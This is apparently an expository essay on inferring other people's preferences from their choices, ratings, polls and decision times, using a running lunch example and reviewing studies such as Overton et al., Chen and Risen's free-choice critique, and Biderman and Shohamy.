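If a preference for Thai food is weak evidence about Indian food, a listener might learn more from plain likes and dislikes. Researchers disagree about which of the two are more informative. Pollmann and Scheibehenne describe arguments for each. Likes are less ambiguous, because someone who likes a film probably likes its actors, plot and genre at least a little, whereas someone who dislikes it may object to only one of them. But negative information attracts more attention, and cooks remember the complaints they get when they serve people something they dislike. Studies of parents predicting their children's tastes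 in food have found support for both sides.

Pollmann and Scheibehenne propose that whichever is rarer, likes or dislikes, is more informative, and that neither is more informative in itself. For example, a waitress with four orders for beer and one for wine needs to remember only who ordered the wine. Information theory measures the information in an event, in bits, as minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. If people like four cuisines in five, a like carries 0.32 bits and a dislike 2.32 bits.

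Suppose half of all diners are easy to please and like 90% of cuisines, while the other half are fussy and like 50%. A listener who knows nothing about Tom should think it 70% likely that he'd enjoy any given cuisine. If she hears that he likes one, then by Bayes's rule he is 64% likely to be easy to please, and her estimate for the next cuisine rises to 76%. If she hears that he dislikes one, he is only 17% likely to be easy to please, and her estimate falls to 57%. The dislike changes her estimate about twice as much as the like does. If the two types liked 50% and 10% of cuisines instead, a like would change her estimate about twice as much as a dislike.

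Pollmann and Scheibehenne tested the idea on what couples know about each other. In their first study, 199 newlywed couples looked at 12 dishes from Dutch restaurant menus and marked which ones they would order and which their partner would. People would order 66% of the dishes. They correctly identified 78% of the dishes their partner would order but only 62% of those the partner wouldn't. In the study of 20 couples, the advantage for likes was 49 points for cuisines, 14 for holidays and an unreliable 5 for films. In data from 58 couples who rated kitchenettes and disliked most of them, the advantage reversed, and people identified dislikes better by 16 points. (The paper describes the ratings from these couples as coded the wrong way round. That is probably a slip, since otherwise they would have disliked most of the food.)

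These raw percentages can mislead. In an example from the paper, Ann likes 90 of 100 dishes. Betty, who knows only that people like most dishes, guesses at random that Ann will like 60 of them. On average she correctly predicts 54 likes and 4 dislikes, which is 60% of Ann's likes and 40% of her dislikes. Pollmann and Scheibehenne therefore divided the number of correct predictions by the number expected by chance. For the newlyweds this ratio was 1.34 for likes and 1.87 for dislikes. Across the domains, the ratio tended to be higher for whichever was rarer, which they take as a sign that people have more specific knowledge of their partner's rare preferences.

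The ratios can't support that conclusion, because the way they're calculated produces the pattern. Say Ann likes 80 of the 100 dishes and Betty predicts that she'll like 80. By chance, Betty would get 64 likes and 4 dislikes right. If she gets 70 likes right, her other 10 predicted likes must be dishes Ann dislikes. Ann dislikes 20 dishes, so Betty correctly predicted the other 10. She beat chance by six dishes in both categories, but the ratio is 70/64, or 1.09, for likes and 10/4, or 2.5, for dislikes. Anyone who beats chance will get the higher ratio for the category in which chance predicts fewer correct answers.

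The evidence still shows that couples did better than chance and relied heavily on what people generally like. Experience may also help. Newlyweds who cooked dinner at least three times a week were 11 points better at judging likes than dislikes, compared with 30 points for those who rarely cooked. A 1996 experiment by West, which Pollmann and Scheibehenne cite, provides better evidence that people notice rare preferences. Participants learning somebody's taste in abstract quilt patterns paid more attention to the rare preferences.

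People can notice a dislike and still misjudge what it implies. In the doctoral thesis *Accidentally Bayesian*, Shen (2016) studied people who took advice from a reviewer after seeing how often the two of them had liked or disliked the same things. They underestimated how similar the reviewer's tastes were to their own, especially when they shared dislikes. They also gave the reviewer's advice more weight than Bayes's rule would, particularly when it was negative. For negative advice, the two errors could cancel out, so people's forecasts of what they'd enjoy were surprisingly accurate.

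### When dislike is a fair conclusion

Sometimes the speaker probably does dislike the rejected option. This is clearest when they dislike even the option they chose. If Ben says that he doesn't care for Thai food but prefers it to Indian, Nadia can infer that he likes Indian food even less, without assuming anything about cuisines in general.

Voting for a candidate in a bitterly divided election can be similar. Imagine 100 voters, of whom 40 like only candidate A, 40 like only candidate B, 5 like both and 15 like neither. If the 5 and the 15 split evenly, each candidate gets 50 votes, and only 5% of A's voters like B. If liking one candidate were unrelated to liking the other, about 20% would. But 15% of A's voters don't like A, so a vote for A is better evidence that the voter doesn't like B than that they like A.

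A political association isn't enough to show that someone dislikes the option they rejected. *Party Over Product* reports five studies in which people overestimated how much partisan cues, such as a coffee company advertising its liberal employee relations, influence what others want to buy. If someone prefers that company's coffee, a listener should be slow to conclude that they dislike coffee from a company with conservative associations.

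Tastes can also conflict because the options lie along a single scale and each person likes only a short stretch of it. Someone who chooses a bedroom at 17 degrees over one at 27 probably dislikes the warmer room. Holidays don't lie on a single scale from lakes to cities, and a person can want quiet in August and theatres in December, so people who believe tastes are narrow are mistaken to treat holidays like room temperatures.

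To tell whether two tastes conflict, a listener needs to know how many people have both. She can compare what share of people who like lakes also like cities with the share of people in general who like cities. If the share is much lower among people who like lakes, liking lakes is evidence of disliking cities. If the shares are the same, it isn't, however different lakes and cities seem. Her sense that the options are opposites is a poor substitute for this comparison, since it misled the participants who heard about Joe.

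The best evidence of whether a particular person dislikes the option they rejected is what they have done and said on other occasions. Tom cooks Indian food most weekends, and if Nadia had known this, it would have outweighed anything she could infer from his answer about Friday. Since she didn't know, she could have asked, "Would you be happy with Indian another week?"

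## Estimating how much worse the rejected option is

Suppose Nadia now knows that Tom likes Indian food. The only Thai restaurant with a free table is forty minutes away and the Indian one is next door, so she needs to know how much more he likes Thai. When Tom said "I prefer Thai to Indian", she learned only which one he likes more.

She can still work out which gaps are likely. If Tom rates food in whole numbers from 1 to 10, 45 pairs of ratings put Thai above Indian. Nine have a gap of one point (from 2 and 1 up to 10 and 9), eight have a gap of two, and only one (10 and 1) has a gap of nine.

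| Gap in points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of all 45 pairs | 20% | 18% | 16% | 13% | 11% | 9% | 7% | 4% | 2% |

If every pair is equally likely, the gap has a 53% chance of being three points or less and a 13% chance of being seven or more. The average gap is 165/45, or 3.667. This is higher than the 3.33 from the arithmetic on menus for two options, because whole-number ratings leave out gaps of less than a point. If Tom had said "I like both", meaning that he rates each above 5, the gap could be at most four.

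### From one person to a poll

In a 2024 blind taste test in Ireland, 72% of nearly 12,000 people chose Pepsi Max over regular Coca-Cola. Overton, Evangelidis and Vosgerau (2024) argue in *People Believe If 90% Prefer A over B* that readers take such a result to mean that people like the winner much more, when they probably like it only a little more.

To estimate the average gap, they suppose that the people who prefer A do so by 3.667 points on average, and that the people who prefer B do so just as strongly. If 90% prefer A, the average gap is

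$$3.667 \times 0.9 - 3.667 \times 0.1 = 2.933$$

| Share who prefer A | Average gap in A's favour |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.667 |
| 90% | 2.933 |
| 80% | 2.200 |
| 70% | 1.467 |
| 60% | 0.733 |
| 50% | 0 |

For the taste test, the same calculation gives 1.6 points.

An average gap of 2.9 points isn't slight, though, since it would separate a rating of 5 from one of nearly 8. The claim that a small gap is more likely than a large one comes from counting the possible pairs of ratings. Overton and colleagues apply this count for one person to whole polls, which is doubtful. If 100 people all prefer A and every pair of ratings is equally likely, the most common gap for one person is a single point, but the average over all 100 will almost always fall between 3 and 4.4.

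The two sides may also differ in how strongly they feel. If 90 people prefer A by one point and 10 people prefer B by nine, then 90% prefer A, yet A and B have the same average rating. The percentage doesn't determine the average gap in ratings, much as one person's ranking doesn't determine how far apart they rate the options. The argument therefore needs evidence from actual ratings.

### Ratings of jokes, beers and films

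Overton and colleagues used three large collections: ratings of 100 jokes by nearly 25,000 people, 1.5 million ratings of beers and 25 million ratings of films. For each pair of items, they kept the people who had rated both and left out ties. They then calculated the percentage who preferred one item over the other, as a poll would, and the average gap between the two ratings. Across thousands of pairs of jokes and more than 150,000 pairs of beers and films, small differences were generally more common than large ones. At each percentage, the average gap was extremely close to the figure from their simulations.

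Individual pairs can deviate from this pattern. On the jokes' scale of −10 to 10, the average gap was 1.8 for a pair where 62% preferred the same joke and 6.2 for a pair where 84% did. The calculation above, adjusted for that scale, gives 1.6 and 4.5. These estimates may be too low because of the assumption of equal strength. When most people find a joke funnier, the few who disagree may do so only mildly. People choose which beers they drink, so the beer ratings may leave out many they would have hated, which would make the gaps look smaller than they are.

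### What people infer from a percentage

People can overestimate the true gap even if it is bigger than a point or two. Overton and colleagues tested this in seven preregistered experiments.

In one study, 86 master's students on a data analytics course read that 500 people had rated two wines from 1 to 6, and that either 60% or 90% of them had rated wine A higher. The students then picked the most likely difference between the wines' average ratings from five ranges, the lowest being "about 0–1 point", with a chance to win 25 euros. The researchers counted the lowest range as correct in both cases. By that standard, 75% of the students overestimated the difference when the figure was 60%, and 93% did when it was 90%.

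The 93% figure overstates the students' error. For ratings from 1 to 6, the researchers' own calculation gives an average gap of 0.47 at 60% agreement and 1.87 at 90%, so "about 1–2 points" was a defensible answer for the students who read 90%. Only 64% of them chose a higher range, which is not reliably more than half. Students also could not underestimate the gap, because the correct answer was the lowest on offer, and choosing at random would have produced an overestimate 80% of the time. Their choices were not random, though, since only 9% picked one of the top two ranges at 60% agreement, compared with 41% at 90%.

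In an experiment with jokes, most people overestimated how much worse the rejected option was. First, 499 people read two jokes, chose the funnier one and rated both from 1 to 10. A joke about managers measuring a flagpole beat one about a dog sending a telegram by 61% to 39%, and the most common gap between a person's two ratings was two points in favour of the flagpole joke. Another 402 people learned the percentages and guessed the most likely gap, using any number from −9 to 9, so they could err in either direction. The average guess was 4.2 among those who had not read the jokes and 3.8 among those who had read and rated them. About four in five guessed too high in both groups, so reading the jokes hardly helped.

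The best evidence comes from an experiment in which 200 people estimated the rating gaps between the beers in two pairs. They learned that 74% of raters preferred one beer in the first pair, and that 94% preferred one beer in the second. For each pair, they distributed 100 raters over the possible gaps, with a 20-cent bonus for matching the real distribution. For the first pair, 90.5% of participants overestimated the average gap, and for the second, 94% did. Nearly everyone also placed too few raters at the smallest gap, half a point.

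To check whether they had picked unusual beers, the researchers looked at every pair in their data with similar agreement. The real average gap was smaller than participants had predicted in 99.9% of the 4,006 pairs with about 74% agreement and 96.6% of the 2,319 pairs with about 94% agreement. This check assumes that participants would have given the same answers about any beers, but it doesn't depend on the doubtful inference from one person to a poll.

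Football fans made a similar error about winning margins. Before one Super Bowl, 62% of the experts polled by ESPN picked the same team to win, and the experts' average prediction was that it would win by about 1 point. Fans who saw only the percentage guessed 13 points. For another game, with 72% agreement, the experts' average was 1.9 points and the fans' guess was 13.6. Some fans may have thought they were being asked for the average margin regardless of which team won. But even that average was less than 5 points if the experts' predictions followed a bell curve.

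### How the error affects choices

How people learn about others' preferences can change what they choose. In another of the experiments, 451 people chose between hotel A at $125 a night and hotel B at $98. When they read that guests had rated the hotels 87 and 75 out of 100 on average, 42% chose A. When they read instead that 70% of guests had rated A higher, 76% chose it. The two descriptions are compatible, because in the researchers' simulations 70% agreement corresponds to an average gap of 12 points.

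The researchers checked whether readers were just comparing the gaps between the numbers, since 70 and 30 are further apart than 87 and 75. They told a third group that "7 out of 10" guests had rated A higher, and 79.5% of this group chose A even though 7 and 3 are only four apart.

The exaggerated gap is probably only part of the explanation. The average ratings also showed that the cheaper hotel was good, on a scale where 50 meant average quality, and the percentage did not. Wide agreement may also attract people for its own sake. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes experiments in which people chose, for instance, between a strategy that 90% of people slightly favoured and one that 60% highly favoured. Most preferred the strategy with wider support, even though they knew how strongly people favoured each one.

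People who see a modest gap in ratings expect too little agreement, just as people who see strong agreement expect too large a gap. Overton and colleagues asked 600 people to predict the winning party's share of the vote in a European election with ten main parties. Some saw a poll in which 42% of citizens said they would vote for that party, and they predicted 43% on average. Others saw how likely the same citizens were to vote for each party, on a scale from 0 to 10. The party averaged 4.5 and its nearest rival 2.7, and these participants predicted only 38%. The party won 54%.

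### Correcting the error

Seeing how gaps are usually distributed helps people estimate them. In a repeat of the beer experiment with 300 people, half were first shown the actual distribution for a pair of beers on which raters had split evenly. Many raters had small gaps in either direction, and few had large ones. Everyone then built the distribution for the pair on which 94% of raters agreed.

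| Error | Without the example | After seeing the example |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimated the average gap | 95% | 61% |
| Overestimated the commonest gap | 77% | 40% |
| Placed too few raters at the smallest gap | 90% | 51% |

Many participants who saw the example drew a single staircase with its top step near zero, which is the right shape, rather than just sliding the staircases along until 94% of raters were on one side. Most still overestimated the average. The example came from the same website and used the same rating scale as the test, so it is unknown whether the lesson would carry over to cars or election candidates.

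In an experiment in his dissertation, Overton asked participants to estimate how much the majority, the minority or both groups liked each option. All three versions reduced the error, but only by a tiny amount compared with showing the distribution.

### When tastes are strongly opposed

Small gaps are no longer the most common when people love one option and hate the other. If 90% of people rate A at 9 and B at 1, and the other 10% do the reverse, the average gap is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 8, or 6.4 points. That is more than twice the 2.933 from the table, even though the level of agreement is the same.

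Overton and colleagues found in simulations that opposed tastes alone don't make large gaps likelier than small ones, even when 90% preferred A and ratings of A and B had a correlation of −0.8. Large gaps become likelier only when ratings have two peaks, with almost everyone near one extreme or the other. You can't tell from the percentage alone whether ratings have two peaks. Ratings of beers and hotels seldom do, but ratings of the candidates in a bitterly divided election might, and then a large gap is a reasonable guess.

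Two-peaked ratings can also make an even split misleading. If half of a crowd rates A at 9 and B at 1 and the other half does the reverse, the poll splits 50–50 and the average gap is zero, although everyone has a strong preference. Overton and colleagues complain that many researchers describe people as indifferent when a choice experiment splits about evenly. They point out that nobody would have concluded from a close poll in 2016 that the average voter liked Trump and Clinton equally.

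Sometimes the percentage is what matters. In the 2020 Democratic primary, Bernie Sanders had a passionate minority behind him, while Joe Biden had wider but milder support. Overton and colleagues argue that a voter judging which of them could beat Trump needed to know how many people preferred each candidate, not how strongly, because every vote counts the same. The same would be true for Nadia if the team voted on where to have lunch, but if she wants everyone to enjoy it, she needs to know how much less each person would like the other option.

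### Ratings and prices

The most direct way to measure the gap is to ask people to rate both options. In the joke experiment, nobody gave a higher rating to the joke they had found less funny, and only 14 of the 499 rated the two jokes equally. So the ratings preserved almost everyone's ranking and added the size of the gap. Ratings are harder to compare between people, because two people who enjoy a meal equally might rate it 8 and 10.

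Willingness to pay measures the gap between two options in a common unit, money. Someone who takes hotel A at $125 over hotel B at $98 has shown that the difference is worth at least $27 to them, and someone who takes B has shown that it is worth no more than that. Asking again with a different price narrows the range. But $27 means less to a rich guest than to a poor one, so willingness to pay a high price can reflect wealth as well as a strong preference. Nadia can use travel time instead of money and ask Tom whether Thai food is worth the forty-minute journey. If he says no, his ranking is unchanged, but he has shown that the gap is worth less to him than the trip.

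### Repeated choices

Someone who keeps choosing the same option probably has a strong preference for it. *Evaluating Risk and Benefit Sensitivity for Cognitive Treatments*, a study of which treatments members of the public would recommend, gives the example of a person who consistently reads a book when they could watch a film. The logistic choice rule turns this into a number. If a person picks A with probability $P$, rearranging the rule gives

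$$\frac{u_A - u_B}{s} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Thai's advantage is therefore 0.41 times a person's noise if they pick it 60% of the time, and 2.2 times their noise if they pick it 90% of the time. Because these are multiples of the noise, neither Nadia nor a system that learns a reward function from choices can work out the gap in points from choices alone.

Repeated choices are also better at measuring weak preferences than strong ones. Suppose the noise is 1 and Nadia sees someone choose Thai at ten lunches out of ten. A person with a gap of one point would do that only 4% of the time, so she can nearly rule out a gap that small. But a person with a gap of three points would do it 62% of the time, and a person with a gap of seven would do it 99% of the time, so she can't easily tell those two gaps apart.

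If Tom chooses Thai on nine Fridays out of ten, the count is some evidence of how much he prefers it, because all ten choices are his. If nine of Nadia's ten colleagues choose Thai on a single Friday, the count mainly shows how widely they share the preference, since each of them may prefer it only slightly.

### Decision time

People usually decide faster when they like one option much more than the other. Researchers have found this with food, risky bets and choices between money now and money later. Participants in *Evaluating Risk and Benefit Sensitivity for Cognitive Treatments* were also quicker to pick a treatment when it was more likely to cure the patient.

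In *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) tested whether observers can infer people's preferences from how quickly they choose. Sixteen people played a version of the Dictator Game, choosing 165 times between two ways of dividing points between themselves and a stranger. The researchers estimated each player's favorite split. All 16 players took longer to choose when, judged by that estimate, the two options were nearly equally good.

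Another 46 people then watched recordings of 12 decisions by each player and estimated that player's favourite split. They saw only the choices for some players, only how long each decision took for others, and both or neither for the rest.

| What observers saw | Correlation between their final estimates and the players' real favourites |
|---|---|
| Neither choices nor times | 0.13 (not reliable) |
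| Times only | 0.41 |
| Choices only | 0.84 |
| Choices and times | 0.84 |

Decision time alone can help. Suppose a player hesitates between keeping 80% of the points and keeping 40%. The two splits are probably about equally far from the player's favourite, which would put it near 60%. A quick decision shows that one split is much closer to the favourite, but not which one. The learning model that matched the observers well assumes that they guess which one from what they already believe about the player. An observer who thinks a player is selfish will assume a quick decision was selfish too, so quick decisions can strengthen a mistaken belief.

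The decision times contained more information than the observers extracted. When Bavard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the times alone, its estimates of the players' favourites had a correlation of 0.83 with estimates from the choices. The researchers also made the observers' task easier by showing them the six fastest and six slowest decisions that were most informative about each player, and leaving out any choice that contradicted the player's usual preference. In ordinary conversation, the link between hesitation and a small gap between the options is bound to be weaker.

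Seeing times as well as choices did not improve these estimates or observers' predictions of four new choices. Bavard and colleagues note that in other studies, people learned more from choices and times together than from choices alone. Their own observers may have had little to gain from times because twelve choices between different splits already reveal a good deal about strength. Nadia heard one answer to one question, so a pause could be more useful to her, though the experiment didn't test that situation.

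She would have to judge the pause against Tom's usual pace. In the learning model, a decision counts as slow only if it takes longer than that player's average. If Tom normally answers at once and this time thinks for several seconds, he may find the two cuisines nearly equal, or he may be wondering what Nadia would like or trying to remember his dinner plans. If he answered by text message an hour later, she can't infer anything from the delay about how he feels about curry.

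## Predicting how the rejected option ranks against a third

Nadia booked the pizzeria because Tom had once said that he preferred Thai food to Indian. His remark gave her a weak reason to favour pizza over Indian food, even though he hadn't mentioned pizza.

### The two-thirds calculation

Tom can rank three cuisines in six ways, and his remark rules out half of them.

| Ranking, best first | Fits "I prefer Thai to Indian" | Pizza above Indian |
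|---|---|---|
| Thai, Indian, pizza | yes | no |
| Thai, pizza, Indian | yes | yes |
| Pizza, Thai, Indian | yes | yes |
| Indian, Thai, pizza | no | no |
| Indian, pizza, Thai | no | no |
| Pizza, Indian, Thai | no | yes |

Pizza beats Indian in two of the three rankings that remain. If all six rankings were equally likely before Tom spoke, his statement raises the probability that he ranks pizza above Indian from one half to two thirds. The arithmetic on menus gives the same result. It put the average liking for the rejected option in a pair at 3.33 out of 10, and a cuisine equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale has a 67% chance of landing above that.

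The calculation assumes that the remark reflects Tom's real ranking. If it does so only 90% of the time, the chance is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or 63%. If the remark is no better than a coin toss, the chance stays at 50%. The calculation also assumes that the ranking lasts until the next lunch. Tom only wanted a change that Friday, so his ranking a month later could easily be different. Finally, it assumes that Nadia didn't offer pizza too. If she had offered all three cuisines and Tom had picked Thai, she would have no reason to favour pizza or Indian over the other.

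Suppose Nadia already knows that Tom rates pizza 5. Because he prefers Thai to Indian, he can rate Indian above 5 only if he rates both above 5, which has a 25% chance. There is therefore a 75% chance that he prefers pizza to Indian.

| Tom's rating for pizza | Chance that pizza beats Indian before his remark | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 5 | 50% | 75% |
| 8 | 80% | 96% |

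Her prediction also depends on what she knows about how much Tom likes Thai food. If he rates Thai 9, Indian could be anywhere below 9, and an unknown cuisine has only a 55% chance of beating Indian. If he rates Thai 3, Indian must be below 3, and the chance is 85%.

### Self-justification or an existing ranking

Psychologists came to this calculation through a dispute about whether choosing changes what people like. Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment in 1956. In it, people rate or rank a set of things, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank them all again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Many researchers took this as self-justification. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable about giving up something good and relieve the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so good after all.

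*The Origins of Cognitive Dissonance* (Egan, Santos and Bloom, 2007) tested for the same effect in 30 four-year-old children and six capuchin monkeys. The children rated stickers by matching each one to one of six faces, from a straight mouth to a big smile. Each child then chose between two stickers they had rated the same, A and B, and next between the rejected sticker and a third with the same rating, C. They took C 63% of the time. In a control group, the experimenter gave each child A or B at random and offered the other one against C, and the children took C 47% of the time.

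The monkeys chose between M&M's of different colours, which they had fetched about equally fast in earlier tests. They took C 60% of the time after making a choice and 38% of the time when the experimenter had let them reach only one of the first two sweets. Egan and colleagues concluded that children and monkeys, like adults, devalue options they have rejected.

M. Keith Chen objected that the first choice might have reflected a ranking that already existed. His *Rationalization and Cognitive Dissonance* (2008) argues that such studies wrongly assume that researchers can measure preferences perfectly. A child may match three stickers to the same face on a six-face scale and still like one slightly more. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, which Chen wrote with Jane Risen, counts the possible orderings of the three stickers. Three of the six put A above B, and two of those three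 also put C above B. If the orderings are equally likely, about two thirds of the children who take A over B should then take C over B even if their preferences never change, which is close to the 63% who did. The control group should be near 50%, because the experimenter hands out the first sticker at random, regardless of what the child prefers.

Chen and Risen compare the error to the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens a door that he knows has no prize behind it. People get the puzzle wrong because they treat his choice of door as random. Similarly, the researchers had treated the children's first choices as if they carried no information.

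The objection explains the monkeys' results less well. In each monkey's first two sessions, Egan and colleagues used the same three colours with and without a choice, and in the second session they withheld the sweet that the monkey had rejected two months earlier. If the monkeys' rankings were stable, C should have been about equally popular in both. Across all the sessions, though, the monkeys took C far less often when they'd had no choice. This still isn't good evidence of self-justification, because the control may have had its own effect. Egan and colleagues suggest that the monkeys saw the experimenter keep one sweet and took it to be the better one.

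### Choosing after the second ranking

The same problem affects experiments that measure ratings. Suppose someone ranks 15 art prints, puts a Monet seventh and a Chagall ninth, and then chooses the Chagall. She probably likes the Chagall more than her first ranking suggested, so it is likely to rise when she ranks the prints again, even if her tastes haven't changed.

To test this, Chen and Risen asked students to rank 15 prints twice and to choose between the ones they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students made this choice before the second ranking, and the others made it afterward. The table shows how many places the chosen and rejected prints moved apart, on average, from the first ranking to the second.

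| | Students who chose between the rankings | Students who chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The students in the last column hadn't yet made the choice when the prints moved apart, so the choice can't have caused the movement. In the first experiment, the two groups did not differ reliably. But the students made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they chose, so they may have had little to justify. In the second experiment, students knew they would get the print they chose, and the difference between the groups was larger, though it fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

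A common older analysis would have missed the problem. It excludes people who choose the item they ranked lower, then compares the rest with a control group whose choices are unknown. When Chen and Risen analysed their first experiment this way, they found apparently reliable evidence of self-justification (p = 0.046).

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that free-choice experiments will show the chosen and rejected items moving apart even if nobody's preferences change, as long as rankings and choices reflect preferences imperfectly. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, by Alós-Ferrer and Shi, gives a counterexample in which stable preferences satisfy all of Chen and Risen's assumptions but the two items can move closer together. The claim does hold when the two items start with identical ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi accept that the design is flawed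 because it can produce a false effect, but they think decades of results in the same direction still probably reflect a real one.

### What remained of the effect

To separate the two explanations, researchers needed choices that revealed nothing about the chooser. Sharot (2010) made participants believe they had chosen between options when the experimenters had set the outcome in advance. The options they thought they had chosen still rose relative to the ones they thought they had rejected. Egan, Bloom and Santos (2009), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, tested children and monkeys again with a blind choice between items hidden inside stockings. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues misled people about which of two faces they had picked, and those people later became more attracted to the faces they wrongly believed they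 had chosen.

A meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that corrected for the flaw in the old experiments. The average effect was a modest 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the researchers found no sign that unpublished studies with null results explained it. So choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat, although the old experiments couldn't show this.

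The effect may not occur with every kind of choice. In *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* (2009), Steinar Holden asked participants to compare items directly. He found no change in their preferences after they chose between items they liked unequally, and at most weak evidence of change when they liked the items equally.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, ran the test closest to Nadia's question, because it measured how an option did against a third. Participants first chose between a lottery, A, and another that was obviously better or worse. The researchers decided at random whether the other lottery was better or worse, and almost anyone would take the better one, so this choice revealed nothing about participants' tastes. Participants then chose between A and a new lottery, B, that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. They picked A almost equally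 often whether they had just accepted or rejected it. The result may not apply to food or art, because lotteries have exact odds and prizes. The first choice also involved no sacrifice, so by Festinger's theory there was nothing to justify.

Both explanations give a listener reason to think the rejected option is more likely to rank below a third. If rejecting Indian food made Tom like it slightly less, pizza would be a little more likely to beat it than the calculation implies. The explanations lead to different conclusions when the speaker didn't really choose. If a caterer sends Thai food by mistake, Nadia learns nothing about how Tom ranks Indian food against pizza.

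### Learning how the chosen option turned out

People also change their minds about a rejected option after learning how the chosen one turned out. In *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, Biderman and Shohamy (2021) asked participants to act as art dealers. Participants picked the painting in each pair that they thought would make more money at auction and wrote down their reasons. Later they learned whether each painting they had picked had made a profit, but heard nothing about the paintings they had passed up. They then chose the more valuable of two paintings they had picked, or of two they had rejected.

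In the main experiment, with 235 participants, people chose the profitable painting 92% of the time when they had picked both. When they had passed up both, they chose the one whose partner had made no profit 57% of the time. They also estimated whether each painting had made a profit:

| Result for the painting they picked | Said that the picked painting made a profit | Said that the passed-up painting made a profit |
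|---|---|---|
| Profit | 95% | 39% |
| No profit | 14% | 54% |

The same pattern appeared in all five experiments, which had 612 participants in total. The researchers never told participants that the results within a pair were connected. Only 22 of the 235 people in the main experiment reported assuming that one painting's failure meant the other's success, and the pattern remained without those 22.

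People who remembered the pairs better showed a stronger bias, and Biderman and Shohamy suggest that deliberating between two options links them in memory. The evidence that memory causes the bias is weaker, because showing some pairs six times instead of twice improved people's memory of them without increasing the bias.

It is sound to infer that the rejected option would have had the opposite result when one option's success makes the other's less likely, as when two candidates compete for one job. If the results are unrelated, this inference isn't sound, and if the chooser is skilled, the reverse can be true. Suppose half of all paintings make a profit. In 100 pairs of unrelated paintings, about 25 will contain two profitable ones, 50 will contain one, and 25 will contain none. Suppose a dealer picks the profitable painting in 35 of the 50 pairs that contain exactly one. Her choice makes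 a profit in 60 pairs, and the other painting would have too in 25 of these (42%). Her choice fails in 40 pairs, and the other painting would have made a profit in 15 of these (38%). So when her choice fails, she should be slightly less hopeful about the painting she passed up. For a dealer who picks at random, the figure is 50% in both cases.

If the two options have something important in common, their results may be similar. In one experiment, Biderman and Shohamy told participants that some pairs of paintings were by the same painter, which is a reason to expect similar prices, but people still inferred the opposite.

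If the Thai lunch had been dreadful, Nadia could reasonably think the Indian restaurant would have been better. But the bad lunch would give her no reason to rank Indian food above pizza, unless she had a separate reason to think the Indian restaurant does well when the Thai one does badly.

### How much weight to give a rejection

A rejected option can lose to a third option without being disliked, and one rejection is only weak evidence that it will lose. The strength of that evidence depends on what else the listener has heard. Under the earlier assumptions about ratings, the chance that pizza beats Indian is as follows.

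| What Nadia has learned | Chance that Tom ranks pizza above Indian |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| He picked Thai from ten cuisines that included Indian but not pizza | 55% |
| He prefers Thai to Indian | 67% |
| He prefers Thai to Indian and Ethiopian to Indian | 75% |
| He prefers Thai, Ethiopian and Vietnamese to Indian | 80% |

If Tom rejects Indian food once from a long menu, the odds that he prefers pizza to it barely rise, but several separate rejections raise them more. Rejections matter only because they lower Nadia's estimate of how much Tom likes Indian food, so they stop mattering once she knows that directly. If she knows that he rates Indian food 8 out of 10 and has no idea what he thinks of pizza, the chance that he ranks pizza higher is 20%, whatever he said about Thai food on Friday.

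## Inferring the reason for a preference

Nadia's prediction about pizza depended on why Tom had turned down Indian food, which she couldn't tell from his ranking.

### Why one choice can't show which feature decided it

Suppose Tom is choosing between two laptops and takes A, which is both lighter and cheaper than B. Before he chose, Nadia thought it equally likely that he cared only about lightness, only about price, or about both. Say each feature he cares about gives A an advantage of 1, and the noise in the logistic choice rule is also 1.

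| What Tom cares about | Chance that he picks A | Nadia's estimate before his choice | Her estimate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness only | 73% | 33% | 31% |
| Price only | 73% | 33% | 31% |
| Both | 88% | 33% | 38% |

His choice makes it a little more likely that he cares about both lightness and price, because someone who cares about both picks A more reliably. But "lightness only" and "price only" remain equally likely. If he made the same choice ten times, the probability of "both" would rise to 76%, leaving the other two at 12% each.

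Lightness may even have counted against A. Suppose another buyer thinks light laptops are flimsy, which takes one point off A's score, but values the saving at three points. A's advantage is then two points, so this buyer picks A 88% of the time, as often as someone who likes both features.

To tell the two reasons apart, Nadia needs a choice where the features conflict. If Tom takes a light, expensive laptop over a heavy, cheap one, "lightness only" becomes 2.7 times as likely as "price only".

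### The most extreme feature

Observers often settle on a reason even when they have seen only one choice. In seven studies, reported in *I know why you voted for Trump*, Barasz, Kim and Evangelidis (2019) found that people infer how much the chooser cared about a feature from how extreme that feature is in the chosen option. The researchers call this the value-weight heuristic, where "weight" means importance to the chooser.

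IESE Insight's *Are We Perceiving More Polarization Than There Actually Is?*, an article from the business school where Barasz then worked, describes the first two studies. Five days after the 2016 American presidential election, 300 Clinton and Trump voters gave the reasons for their vote and guessed the other side's. Clinton voters tended to think that Trump's immigration policy had been important to his supporters. Trump voters put more weight on his economic policies, which were less extreme. The more important Clinton voters thought immigration had been to Trump voters, the less favourably they viewed them.

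The second study did not involve politics. More than 200 people judged how extreme the weather was in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, and Fort Worth, Texas, and how much it had mattered to a hypothetical person who moved there. Those who thought the weather more extreme also thought it had mattered more. According to Esade, the business school where Evangelidis works, this held when the researchers controlled for the city. Two people could therefore infer different reasons for the same move because they held different views of the weather.

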